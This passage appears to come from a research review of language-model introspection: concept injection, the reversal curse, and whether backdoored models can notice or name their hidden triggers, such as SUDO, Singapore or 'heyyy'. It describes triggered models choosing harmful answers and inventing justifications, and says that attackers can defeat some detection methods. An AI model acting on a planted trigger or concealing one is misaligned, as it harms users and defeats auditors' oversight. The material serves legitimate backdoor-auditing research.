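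They then used questions that a model couldn't get right just by being pushed towards "yes". When told that one of ten sentences had been altered, the model picked the right one up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It also identified the stronger of two injections with up to 83% accuracy, against 50% by chance, and did better when the strengths were further apart. This comparison is the most direct evidence that a model's reports can track the size of an internal change. The results held only for injections in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance after about layer 10. They attribute this to the model needing 10 to 15 further layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, while the network steadily damps the disturbance. In Opus 4.1 the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through, so the useful depth evidently varies with the model and the task.

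A model can notice a change without being able to name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen claimed an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so its guesses look like what it would say without any information about the injected concept.

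Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. Detection was fragile too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, it reported a feeling of having hands in 29% of coherent answers, though it claimed injections more often than that.

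If this is right, and a fine-tuned trait acts like a permanent injection, the trait meets the condition in which models name concepts best, but models would name it only because the word for it has become likelier. A model would then give a default answer about a habit that doesn't favour any particular word, however prominent the habit was.

Whether a model reports a change also depends on how readily it says "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a learned default of answering "No" that the evidence of an injection has to overcome. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activity raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In the trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, the injection had often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" 10- to 1,000-fold in the middle layers, before late layers suppressed the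 "yes". Two models with equally prominent changes can therefore differ in what they report because their developers trained them to talk about themselves differently.

### Is the explanation circular?

Salience can explain which changes models report only if researchers can measure it without asking the model. If a salient change were just one the model notices, the explanation would be circular. Researchers can avoid this because the divergence is calculated from the two models' probabilities alone, and Minder and colleagues' agent could often identify the training topic before exchanging any messages with the model.

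Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared how well a model and an outside classifier could identify the same internal change. They altered the activity of OLMo 3 32B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, on one of nine sentences. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the model's activity. Before any training of the model, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, exactly chance. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. So the change became easy to detect early on, and what improved afterwards was mainly the model's ability to report it. When the researchers made the change at the seventh layer instead of the first, the finished model's accuracy dropped to 37.7%.

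The salience explanation can be tested if salience is measured independently of the reports, and some results support it. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models trained on wrong trivia answers shifted strongly and coherently in both self-ratings and behaviour, while models trained on insecure code shifted less in both. Kutsyk and Zieliński followed a model as it learned to switch into French on a trigger. At checkpoints where it had barely learned the habit, at most 8% of prompts produced a correct report, compared with more than half once it had learned it well. They saved no checkpoint in between, so it is unclear whether reports appear at a threshold or increase gradually with the habit.

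However, other results suggest that the size of a behavioural change doesn't determine how much a model's self-report changes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares several families of changes to models' internal representations, measuring each effect in standard deviations of a control. The family labelled "own choices" moved risk-taking by a median of 42.1, more than any other, but moved self-reports by only 1.8, which is within the control's range. Families aimed at dispositions did the reverse, with medians of 6.6 and 8.9 on self-report and almost no effect on behaviour. Only 7% of the "own choices" effect carried over to a second risk task, though, so it may have been too narrow to be a trait that the models could report. The size of an internal change doesn't seem to determine reporting either. In *A mechanistic study of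 language model introspection*, three models located an injected concept among ten positions in 44% to 66% of trials, but stayed below the 10% chance level when the injection was a random vector of the same length.

The argument can still become circular if researchers look at the reports first and then pick whichever measure of salience agrees with them. The fairest test would fix the measure in advance. Researchers could train one copy of a model to take risks and another to bring up tidal pools, stop each when it has diverged from the original by the same amount on the same ordinary prompts, and ask both what has changed. If the first copy reported its change and the second did not, salience would not explain the difference.

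## Why associations are stored in one direction

Training can teach a model to produce B when it reads A without teaching it to produce A when it reads B. Questions about risk-taking follow the order the model practised, from situation to behaviour, while questions about a trigger require it to go from behaviour to situation. If the model has stored the link in only one direction, it will fail to name the trigger, even if it has all the words it needs and the learned change is large.

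### The invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it on fictional people. They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty of these facts always appeared in training with the name first, and thirty with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that models could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 short training documents.

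The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these documents and then asked about the facts in new wordings. When the description came first in training, the largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description half the time, partly because a long description is harder to match exactly. When the questions reversed the training order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

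A score of zero can hide partial learning, so *The Reversal Curse* also tested whether the correct name had become more likely than a random one. It compared the two in three training runs at each of four model sizes, and none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. Training on 40,000 documents, using different training settings and switching to a Llama model didn't help either.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested models on real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had correctly named and asked for their child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This test was less controlled than the one with invented facts, because it reversed only the pairs GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, and the researchers couldn't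 see how often each order occurred in its training data. OpenAI might also have trained GPT-4 to avoid talking about private individuals, but Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

The experiment closest to dispositions trained models on instructions. Some models saw "Answer *question* with *answer*", and others saw "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". The two forms mean the same thing, and both groups also saw 1,000 worked examples of instructions carried out. On new questions, the models trained with the question first gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time. The others did so less than 7% of the time, which is probably chance. So a written rule had no effect on behaviour if the text put the behaviour before the situation.

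### How the loss leaves out one direction

Next-token training minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to lower $L$. In the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", every term for the title has Daphne's name in the text before it, so the adjustment strengthens whatever in the network leads from the name to the title. Her name comes first, so no term trains the model to predict it from the title. The terms for her name train the model, at most, to expect that a sentence like this may open with it.

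Berglund and colleagues sketch the same explanation in terms of representations. The update may add information about the title to the network's representation of Daphne. Changing the title's representation as well would make sense, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted the title from the name.

In a sense the missing direction is still in the model. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(B\mid A)\,P(A)}{\sum_{A'}P(B\mid A')\,P(A')},$$

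and the model has learned $P(B\mid A)$. Someone with a list of the invented names could put each into a prompt, see how likely the model finds the title after it, and pick Daphne. But a single pass through the network doesn't run this search. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, point out that without a list the search would have to cover every possible sequence of tokens, which is infeasible.

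Chat fine-tuning usually narrows the loss further. Each example consists of a user's message and a response, and developers commonly sum the loss over the response only:

$$L_{\text{chat}}=-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{response}}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the shop with the generous refunds trains its model on emails about cracked teapots. Training changes how the network processes the word "teapot", making a refund offer more likely after it, but doesn't teach the model to write the word. If someone later asks which customers get refunds, the model has to produce a word that appeared many times in this training as input but never as output.

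Computing the loss only on responses makes reversal harder, but it can't be the cause of the reversal curse, since Berglund's group computed the loss on whole documents and reversal still failed. A model trained on whole documents learns that "Daphne Barrington" is a likely thing to write, whereas a chat-trained model doesn't learn even that about words that occur only in users' messages. The added difficulty should be smaller where the response repeats the customer's words ("I'm sorry to hear about your teapot"), because the model is then trained to produce them.

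The nearest experimental evidence comes from Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models to restore hidden words in facts. When the hidden words sometimes included the fact's first entity, the models answered reversed questions with 16.7% to 100% accuracy, depending on the data set and method. When the first entity was always visible, so the model never had to work it out from the rest, reversal accuracy was 0% on all three data sets where they could run this comparison.

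A model can learn a concept without being trained to say the word for it. In the game Make Me Say, the model's own messages avoid the target word, such as "ring", yet models trained on the game could often identify it afterwards. Those messages are presumably about related topics, so training still pushes the model towards the concept of a ring, which makes the word easy to produce, whereas a teapot has no such connection with refunds.

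### Why a fact in the prompt is easy to reverse

Berglund's group also put each invented fact in the prompt and asked about it in the reverse direction. GPT-3 models of every size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one.

Suppose the prompt states that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and then asks who directed it. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on all earlier positions but not later ones. The name and the title both come before the answer, so the network can match the title in the question with the title in the statement and copy the name next to it. Without the statement, the network has only the title to start from, and training taught it to go from Daphne's name to the film, not from the film to her name.

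In small models trained on template sentences, reversal failures come from the order of names in training, not from a failure to understand inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training models from scratch on invented families. If training contains only "A is the father of B", then "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the answer still goes from A to B. "Who is the father of B?" uses the relation as training stated it, but the answer goes from B to A. Under good training conditions, the models got over 95% of the first kind right and did far worse on the second. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no inverse to learn. It nearly vanished for facts about people's jobs, which training gave in both orders. Zhu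 and colleagues did not test reversal in models pretrained on ordinary text.

### Three explanations and their remedies

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, attribute the reversal curse to the training objective. If next-token prediction is responsible, the same model trained on the same facts with a different objective should be able to reverse them. They tested this on GLM, a model family that can also be trained by blank infilling, where the model fills in a hidden span using the text on both sides of it. When the hidden span is the name, the loss does include the probability of the name given the description. They trained rank-32 adapters on name-first facts from Berglund's data.

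| Model | Objective | Asked in training order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM 2B | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM 10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM 10B | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0% |
| Llama 13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0% |

Reversed questions score higher than forward ones under blank infilling because their answers are short names. Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama to a similar objective, which raised its reverse accuracy by about 70 points. This required changing the attention mechanism during training, including a correction to how the model encodes positions, because a left-to-right model was never trained to use later text. The trained model still writes from left to right. Diffusion language models, which fill in text without a fixed order, are a more drastic alternative. Zhu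 and colleagues found that such a model was about four points better on reversed questions than on forward ones, though they warn that their diffusion training was not fully mature.

A simpler remedy keeps the objective and changes the data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, leaving chosen pieces such as names intact. This doubles the number of tokens. When both methods used the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinarily trained ones. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more ordinary data won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and even the whole internet won't contain every one in both orders. Researchers have also used reversed data to get models to name hidden triggers.

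With such remedies, the model probably stores a fact and its reverse separately, rather than as one fact it can recall in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activity for a fact and for its reverse in models that could answer both, and the two were far apart. In a decoder-only model like today's chat models, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a step in that activity led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The researchers conclude that the models had stored two separate entries, although they can't rule out a more complicated link. If this holds for dispositions, training a model on reversed examples would give it a habit and a separate record of when the habit applies. Even while the model's reports were accurate, they would come from the record rather than the habit, so later training could change the habit and leave the reports wrong.

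In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) think the training objective only partly explains why associations are stored in one direction. They trained ordinary transformers on abstract facts in which each entity had its own single symbol. Five of every eight entities appeared in facts given in both directions, and for the rest the models saw one direction and had to infer the other. The models did this with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always comes first and 0.5 is the score if it always comes second. When Wang and Sun gave the same entities two-token names, accuracy was 0.0%, whatever the number of layers.

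They suggest two causes. One is inconsistency: the network represents Daphne one way when it reads her name and another way when it is about to write it, and nothing ties the two together. The other is entanglement. Suppose two entities $a$ and $b$ have overlapping names and therefore activate overlapping sets of neurons, with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After one training step of size $\eta$ on the loss $L$, the representation of $a$ changes by

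$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first part is what the model should learn about $a$. The second part spills over from what the model is learning about $b$, and disappears only if the two sets of neurons don't overlap. So learning about Daphne Barrington slightly changes what the model has stored about every other person named Daphne.

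To test this, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts at the level of concepts instead of words, which enforces consistency. It could reverse facts, but it got worse as they added layers or let more entities share a first or last name. Making the network wider helped a little. A memory layer that gives each name its own slot helped much more, but only with the concept-level design. They acknowledge that the model is hand-built for the task. The designer has to know in advance where in the network the concepts are represented, and the memory layer would interfere if one thing had two names.

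Their account predicts that short, distinctive names should be easier to reverse, and a different kind of experiment supports this. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented married couples. After training on sentences that named Alice's husband as Bob, the model scored 0% when asked for Bob's wife. They then added sentences that carry no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", and accuracy rose to about 50%. It was close to 100% with one-token names and 10% with three-token names.

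Ma and colleagues also prove, for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions, that forward-only training gives every candidate name the same score on the reversed question, which matches what Berglund's group had measured in GPT-3. With the added sentences, training reaches a different solution that contains the reverse link. The method takes almost no extra work, but it is sensitive to details. Replacing the roundabout sentence with the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work. Success also depended on repeating the forward facts and on a training setting called weight decay, with accuracy of 12% at one value and 55% at another. The model also tended to learn a wrong shortcut, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

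Ma's proof covers only training with no reversed facts, so it doesn't contradict Wang and Sun, whose models learned to reverse with no such trick. Those models saw most entities in both directions and could learn reversal as a rule. Fine-tuning a chat model on a habit is like Ma's case, since every example goes from the user's message to the response.

Nwadike and colleagues explain why models can often get from later text to earlier text despite the reversal curse. Many texts contain repeated pieces, which they call cycle tokens. The phrase "star-spangled banner" comes up several times in the US national anthem, so a model that reaches it again can continue from an earlier occurrence and produce an earlier line while still going forwards. In a toy version, a small model memorized sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Starting from 264, it could then produce 79 and, from there, 155.

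This worked almost perfectly, even with 64 tokens between the starting point and its repetition. It failed when the model had also learned a different continuation for the same pair of tokens. When one cycle token led to $n$ possible continuations, the chance of getting the right one fell to $1/n$. If this account is right, a model can recover a situation from a behaviour when its training text returns to the situation afterwards. A long support conversation that returns to the teapot could provide such a loop, but a single message and response does not, unless the response repeats the customer's words. Even with such a loop, a model limited to a one-word answer can't generate enough text to go round it.

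The three explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest. The training objective explains why one-directional examples don't teach the reverse by themselves. Wang and Sun explain why a model doesn't learn reversal as a general rule, though it has presumably seen many facts in both orders. The text cycles explain some of the exceptions. For a habit learned from ordinary chat fine-tuning, all three predict that the model will fail on questions that go from the behaviour to the situation.

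### Larger models and reasoning models

In the controlled experiments, GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion weights all failed, so size alone didn't help. Newer models do much better on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the newest being GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models. A direct question asked for the entity that came later in the article, and a reverse question asked for the one that came first. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones without reasoning. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on the reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

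These figures don't show that large models can now reverse what they learned in one direction, because the training data may contain the same fact in both directions. Wikipedia may mention the band Oasis before the club where it first played, but other pages may well mention the club first. The training data has no such pages for a habit that a company trained into its model last month.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from several answers, and for nine models they were easier. They take this to mean that models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that a multiple-choice question puts "Oasis" in the prompt, so the model can check that option using the forward link from Oasis to the club. We would then expect the model to recognize the right answer even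 if the reverse link doesn't exist.

Reasoning may help for a similar reason. A model that can write before it answers can list bands from Manchester and check each against what it remembers about their first concerts. This is the search that Bayes' rule requires, limited to a few likely candidates. Calderon and colleagues favour another view, that reasoning helps the model find a fact it has stored, the way people recall a name on the tip of their tongue. They report that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Both views predict this, since checking a candidate also requires the stored forward fact.

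If the search explanation is right, a reasoning model could use the same kind of search to work out some of the situations in which it behaves a certain way. Asked when it offers refunds, it could imagine emails about a teapot, a late parcel and an item in the wrong size, and consider how it would reply to each. This would work only if it thinks of the right situation and responds to the imagined situation as it would to a real one.

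The question must also have a definite answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts a question as a valid reversal only if the forward fact supports its answer, and questions about many habits don't meet that condition. If the shop's model refunds kettles and lamps as readily as teapots, "teapots" is at best part of the answer, and the model may leave it out without having forgotten anything.

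## Hidden triggers: recognised but not named

An auditor who suspects a backdoor can ask a model whether its behaviour depends on a hidden condition, whether a particular word is that condition, or what the condition is. To say that a condition exists, the model only needs some sign that its behaviour varies. To judge a proposed trigger, it can use the link from trigger to behaviour that it learned in training, because the trigger is now in the prompt. To name the trigger unaided, it has to go from behaviour to trigger, the direction that the reversal curse blocks.

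### Does a condition exist?

There is little evidence that models can reliably report whether they have a hidden trigger. Atticus Wang and colleagues trained models to gamble only when a cue was present, and those models did badly at reporting that they had a trigger.

Even a "yes" would be hard to interpret, because fine-tuning on odd material might make a model more likely to agree that something is wrong with it, just as strong injections made small Llama models more likely to say "yes" to anything. Comparing the model with its original doesn't rule this out, because the original never saw the odd material. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used a better comparison for a different purpose. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If the backdoored model said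 "yes" more often than its control, the difference would have to come from its learned dependence on the trigger, not from exposure to strange strings.

### Is this the condition?

Models are better at identifying a trigger when it appears in the prompt. *backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes versions of Qwen3, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with three different triggers: the country Singapore, the year 2026 and the greeting "heyyy". The training examples contained no reasoning. When the trigger appeared and the model chose a harmful answer, its reasoning attributed the choice to the trigger in 100% of cases for Singapore, 25% for 2026 and 60% for "heyyy", which the model took to mean that the user wanted the worst possible option.

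A model that has just decided to do something harmful might blame any unusual string in the prompt. The researchers tested for this by putting two possible triggers in each prompt, in random order, only one of which they had planted in training. Qwen3-32B mostly discussed the planted one. When they swapped the roles of the two triggers in a second model, its reasoning switched to the other trigger. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 failed the same test.

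The models correctly identified which word mattered, but they often invented the reasons they gave. One suggested that fraud and corruption might be acceptable in Singapore, a country with little corruption.

This setting is more favourable than asking "Is your trigger Singapore?" in an empty conversation. The trigger was active, so the model could notice its ongoing effect, much as it could with an injected concept. The model also reasoned before it answered, so its sentence about Singapore may have helped cause the choice it seemed to explain. The experiment shows that a model can mention a learned trigger when the trigger is present, but it provides little evidence about what a model can report when the trigger is absent.

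### What is the condition?

Shen and colleagues measure naming by overlap. They explain to the model what a backdoor is, show it a request that it ought to refuse, and ask for a trigger that would make it comply. They draw $k$ guesses for each request and keep the one closest to the real trigger. If $s$ is the real trigger and $s'$ the guess, the score is

$$\frac{|s'\cap s|}{|s'\cup s|},$$

the text they share divided by the text they contain between them. An exact match scores 1 and a guess with nothing in common scores 0. The researchers average the score over 100 requests. This is a generous measure, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't pick out the best of 200 guesses.

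After ordinary fine-tuning, both of their models scored 0 no matter how many guesses they made. The researchers then tried reversed training, in which the model also sees each example with the prompt and response swapped, so it practises writing the prompt that led to a response. This raised the scores to 0.02 and 0.042 at 200 guesses per request. A model would score 0.02 if it guessed the exact trigger for two requests in a hundred and got the rest completely wrong.

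Betley's group had more success with reversed training on larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because small models are worse at reasoning and because the triggers in Shen's study were more complex. Betley's group also used a different test. They gave the model a bad response, asked for a whole prompt that might have produced it, and checked whether the trigger appeared in that prompt. This is almost exactly the task the model was trained on in reversed training, so it could pass by producing a familiar kind of text and still be unable to identify SUDO as its trigger.

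Shen and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. They attached each guess to ten requests of the relevant kind, ran these through a frozen copy of the backdoored model, and rewarded the guess according to how often the copy misbehaved, with a bonus for shorter guesses. In the SUDO model, the guess "fake weight loss drug" received a reward of 0.09, "SUDO" followed by a nonsense word received 0.833, and "SUDO" alone received 0.975. Average reward stayed near zero at first, then reached about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. Reward jumped suddenly like this for four of the five backdoors. After training, with only five guesses per request, overlap scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.

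### Self-knowledge or search

The jump that Shen and colleagues describe as the emergence of "backdoor self-awareness" isn't evidence of self-knowledge. The reward comes from trying guesses out on the backdoored model, and anyone with access to that model could do the same without knowing anything about its training. The jump is sudden because the model has nothing to learn from while every guess fails. Once a guess works, each reward makes it more likely, so it spreads quickly.

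The details of the method also look like search. The researchers stored guesses that had earned high rewards and fed them back into training. Without this step, reward for a model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" levelled off at about 0.3, although the model had guessed the correct trigger 13 times. The written reasoning doesn't show where the answers came from. In one late example, the model discussed a request about treating schizophrenia, noted that it might be harmful if a backdoor existed, and then proposed "SUDO", though nothing in the discussion led to that word.

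The strongest evidence that the model had already learned something about the trigger is that reinforcement learning failed on models without prior reversed training. If reinforcement learning were only a search, the same feedback should have worked on both kinds of model. The 13 correct guesses are also hard to explain as luck. At the reported settings, a run draws about 8,000 guesses, and a model with no trace of "ILoveAppleJuice" would not write it once in 600 tries. Reversed training probably left that trace, because it trains the model to write the trigger as well as read it.

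The result is probably a search that starts from a faint memory. Researchers could separate the effects of memory and feedback by giving a model feedback from a copy with a different trigger. If it found the copy's trigger as fast as its own, the feedback would explain its success. Either way, by the end of training the model has been rewarded many times for writing "SUDO" in reply to this prompt, so its later answers may be accurate without being grounded.

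### The right answer to the wrong question

Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own behaviour could leave out the trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability 0.98 when the trigger $T$ is present and 0.01 when it is absent, and that one prompt in a million contains the trigger. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the trigger was present, given misbehaviour $M$, is

$$P(T\mid M)=\frac{0.98\times 10^{-6}}{0.98\times 10^{-6}+0.01\times(1-10^{-6})}\approx 0.000098.$$

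The trigger accounts for about one misbehaviour in ten thousand, but it makes misbehaviour 98 times as likely. That ratio doesn't depend on how common the trigger is.

Now suppose that one user in twenty is rude, and that the model misbehaves with rude users 3% of the time. Rudeness only triples the risk, but rude users account for about 14% of all misbehaviour. If an auditor asks "What is usually going on when you misbehave?", a perfect reasoner should mention rude users or say that mostly nothing unusual is going on, and it would be right to leave out the trigger. To find the trigger, the auditor should ask which short addition to a prompt would raise the risk most.

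The template for reversed training asks for the *most likely* question that could have led to a response, and the answer can leave out the trigger. This wording suits the training data because triggers were common there. If one prompt in ten contains the trigger, the same two probabilities make it responsible for 92% of misbehaviour. A model trained on such data might therefore name a trigger that it would be right to leave out if asked about ordinary use. The reward in reinforcement learning fits the better question, because it scores each candidate by how often the model misbehaves when the candidate is present. That question is harder to answer, though, because the model has to think of the candidate first.

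Real triggers can be weaker than the one in the example. Shen and colleagues' SUDO model complied with 79% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 14.5% when it was absent, a ratio of about 5.5. The ratio was about 3 for the trigger that made a model write vulnerable code.

Letting a model write freely has the same base-rate problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that misbehaves when a prompt shows an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the backdoor.

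### Is the trigger in the weights?

Training seems to store triggers in a recoverable form, at least in small models, so a failure to store them does not seem to explain why models can't name them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model's weights with those of its original and measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore ranks tokens by how far their scores exceed their averages across a few harmless fine-tuned versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It put a piece of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. This is a preprint by a single researcher, the task is synthetic,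 and attackers who know the method can defeat it.

A trace of the trigger in the weights doesn't necessarily identify it as a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues developed a related method and applied it to their control models, which had seen the same trigger with normal answers, and the trigger ranked just as high. The method therefore finds what the model learned to read in fine-tuning, and someone still has to test whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour. In Khilar's models, restoring every weight the method examines to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The trace is therefore a by-product of training on the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it.

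Both methods, like Minder and colleagues' traces, depend on a comparison with other models. When no comparison is available, training a model to describe itself can partly make up for it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up its own hidden topic, such as basketball, when a message began with the right three-digit code. They then trained a separate adapter to make such copies describe themselves, and tested it on 100 copies not used in its training. When asked for the topic without being given the code, copies of one small Qwen model averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger not used in its training.

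The researchers then trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 right in any of the five models they tried. They expected random guessing to have about a 50% chance of getting one right across all 500 attempts.

Goel and colleagues compare the model to a computer program that says "yes" only if its input has a particular cryptographic hash. Anyone reading the program can see that it can say "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is practically impossible. Likewise, a model can report a hidden topic by producing a weak version of the behaviour, but to report the trigger it would have to work backwards from its trigger detector to an input that activates it. They call this explanation partly speculation. The analogy exaggerates the difficulty in their own case, because a user could try all thousand three-digit codes. It fits better when the model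 has to answer at once, without trying any codes.

### A signal that language features miss

Even when a trigger is present, the network may carry its effect in a form that is hard to put into words. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model that switches from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. The model's developers planted this trigger during pretraining as a harmless test case.

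The researchers traced the signal by replacing parts of the network's activity with those from a run in which they had destroyed the trigger. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads move information about the trigger phrase to the last position of the text. The signal then passes through the middle layers at that position. Disrupting the position at any layer removed nearly all of the push towards French, though it could also make the model's output incoherent. At the last layer, a single component accounts for about 63% of the total effect of turning the signal into French words.

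Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. For English text followed by the trigger, after which the model writes French, the probes' estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then near one at the last.

They interpret this to mean that the signal travels at right angles to the model's ordinary direction for French. They acknowledge that the evidence for this geometry is weaker than the evidence for the causal path, because the direction for French is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. They studied one model and one trigger, and backdoors from fine-tuning may work differently.

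If other triggers work this way, they violate one of the assumptions in the argument from available concepts. A model surely has the concept "French", but here its behaviour doesn't use that concept until the last step. If the model relied on its usual features for French to describe itself, they would become active too late for it to compose a sentence. This remains an inference, because the experiment didn't ask the model to describe itself. However, in the Qwen3 models, at least some triggers do affect what a model writes about them.

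### Meaningful triggers and arbitrary strings

A trigger such as "any prompt about fruit" should be easier to report than a string such as "ILoveAppleJuice", because the model already has a concept for it and many descriptions would count as correct. The LessWrong post *discovering backdoor triggers* describes backdoors that respond to a topic, such as fruit or astrology, in prompts written to avoid the obvious words. A researcher who read automatically generated labels for the model's internal features needed about ten minutes to write a prompt that set one off. But the researcher could see the features and test the prompt.

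Models' own statements are less clear evidence that a trigger's meaning matters. Qwen3 named "heyyy" as the cause more often than the year 2026, the opposite of what we would expect if meaning were decisive. But three triggers are too few to establish a pattern, and in that experiment the model only had to notice a trigger in its prompt. Meaning ought to help most when the model has to name a trigger that is absent from its prompt. A reasoning model that tried out imagined prompts might well think of fruit, but would be unlikely to think of a particular nonsense string.

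Petrowitsch and colleagues built two models that could be used to test how much a trigger's meaning affects whether a model can name it. One brings up whales when the prompt contains an arbitrary code, and the other when the prompt is about classical music. Since the behaviour is the same, we could ask both models when they talk about whales and compare their answers.

The scoring would need some care, because inputs other than the exact planted trigger can often set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also made backdoored models give harmful answers. Gaperon's Latin phrase works at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time when fully reversed. In one of Shen and colleagues' models, the planted trigger was a character repeated ten times, and the trained model answered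 with the same character repeated five times. That answer set off the backdoor but scored only about half on overlap. Their code model also proposed ordinary phrases that nobody had planted but that still made it write vulnerable code. The overlap measure counts such phrases as failures, though for an auditor they are accurate reports of when the model misbehaves.

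## How precisely models report learned preferences in numbers

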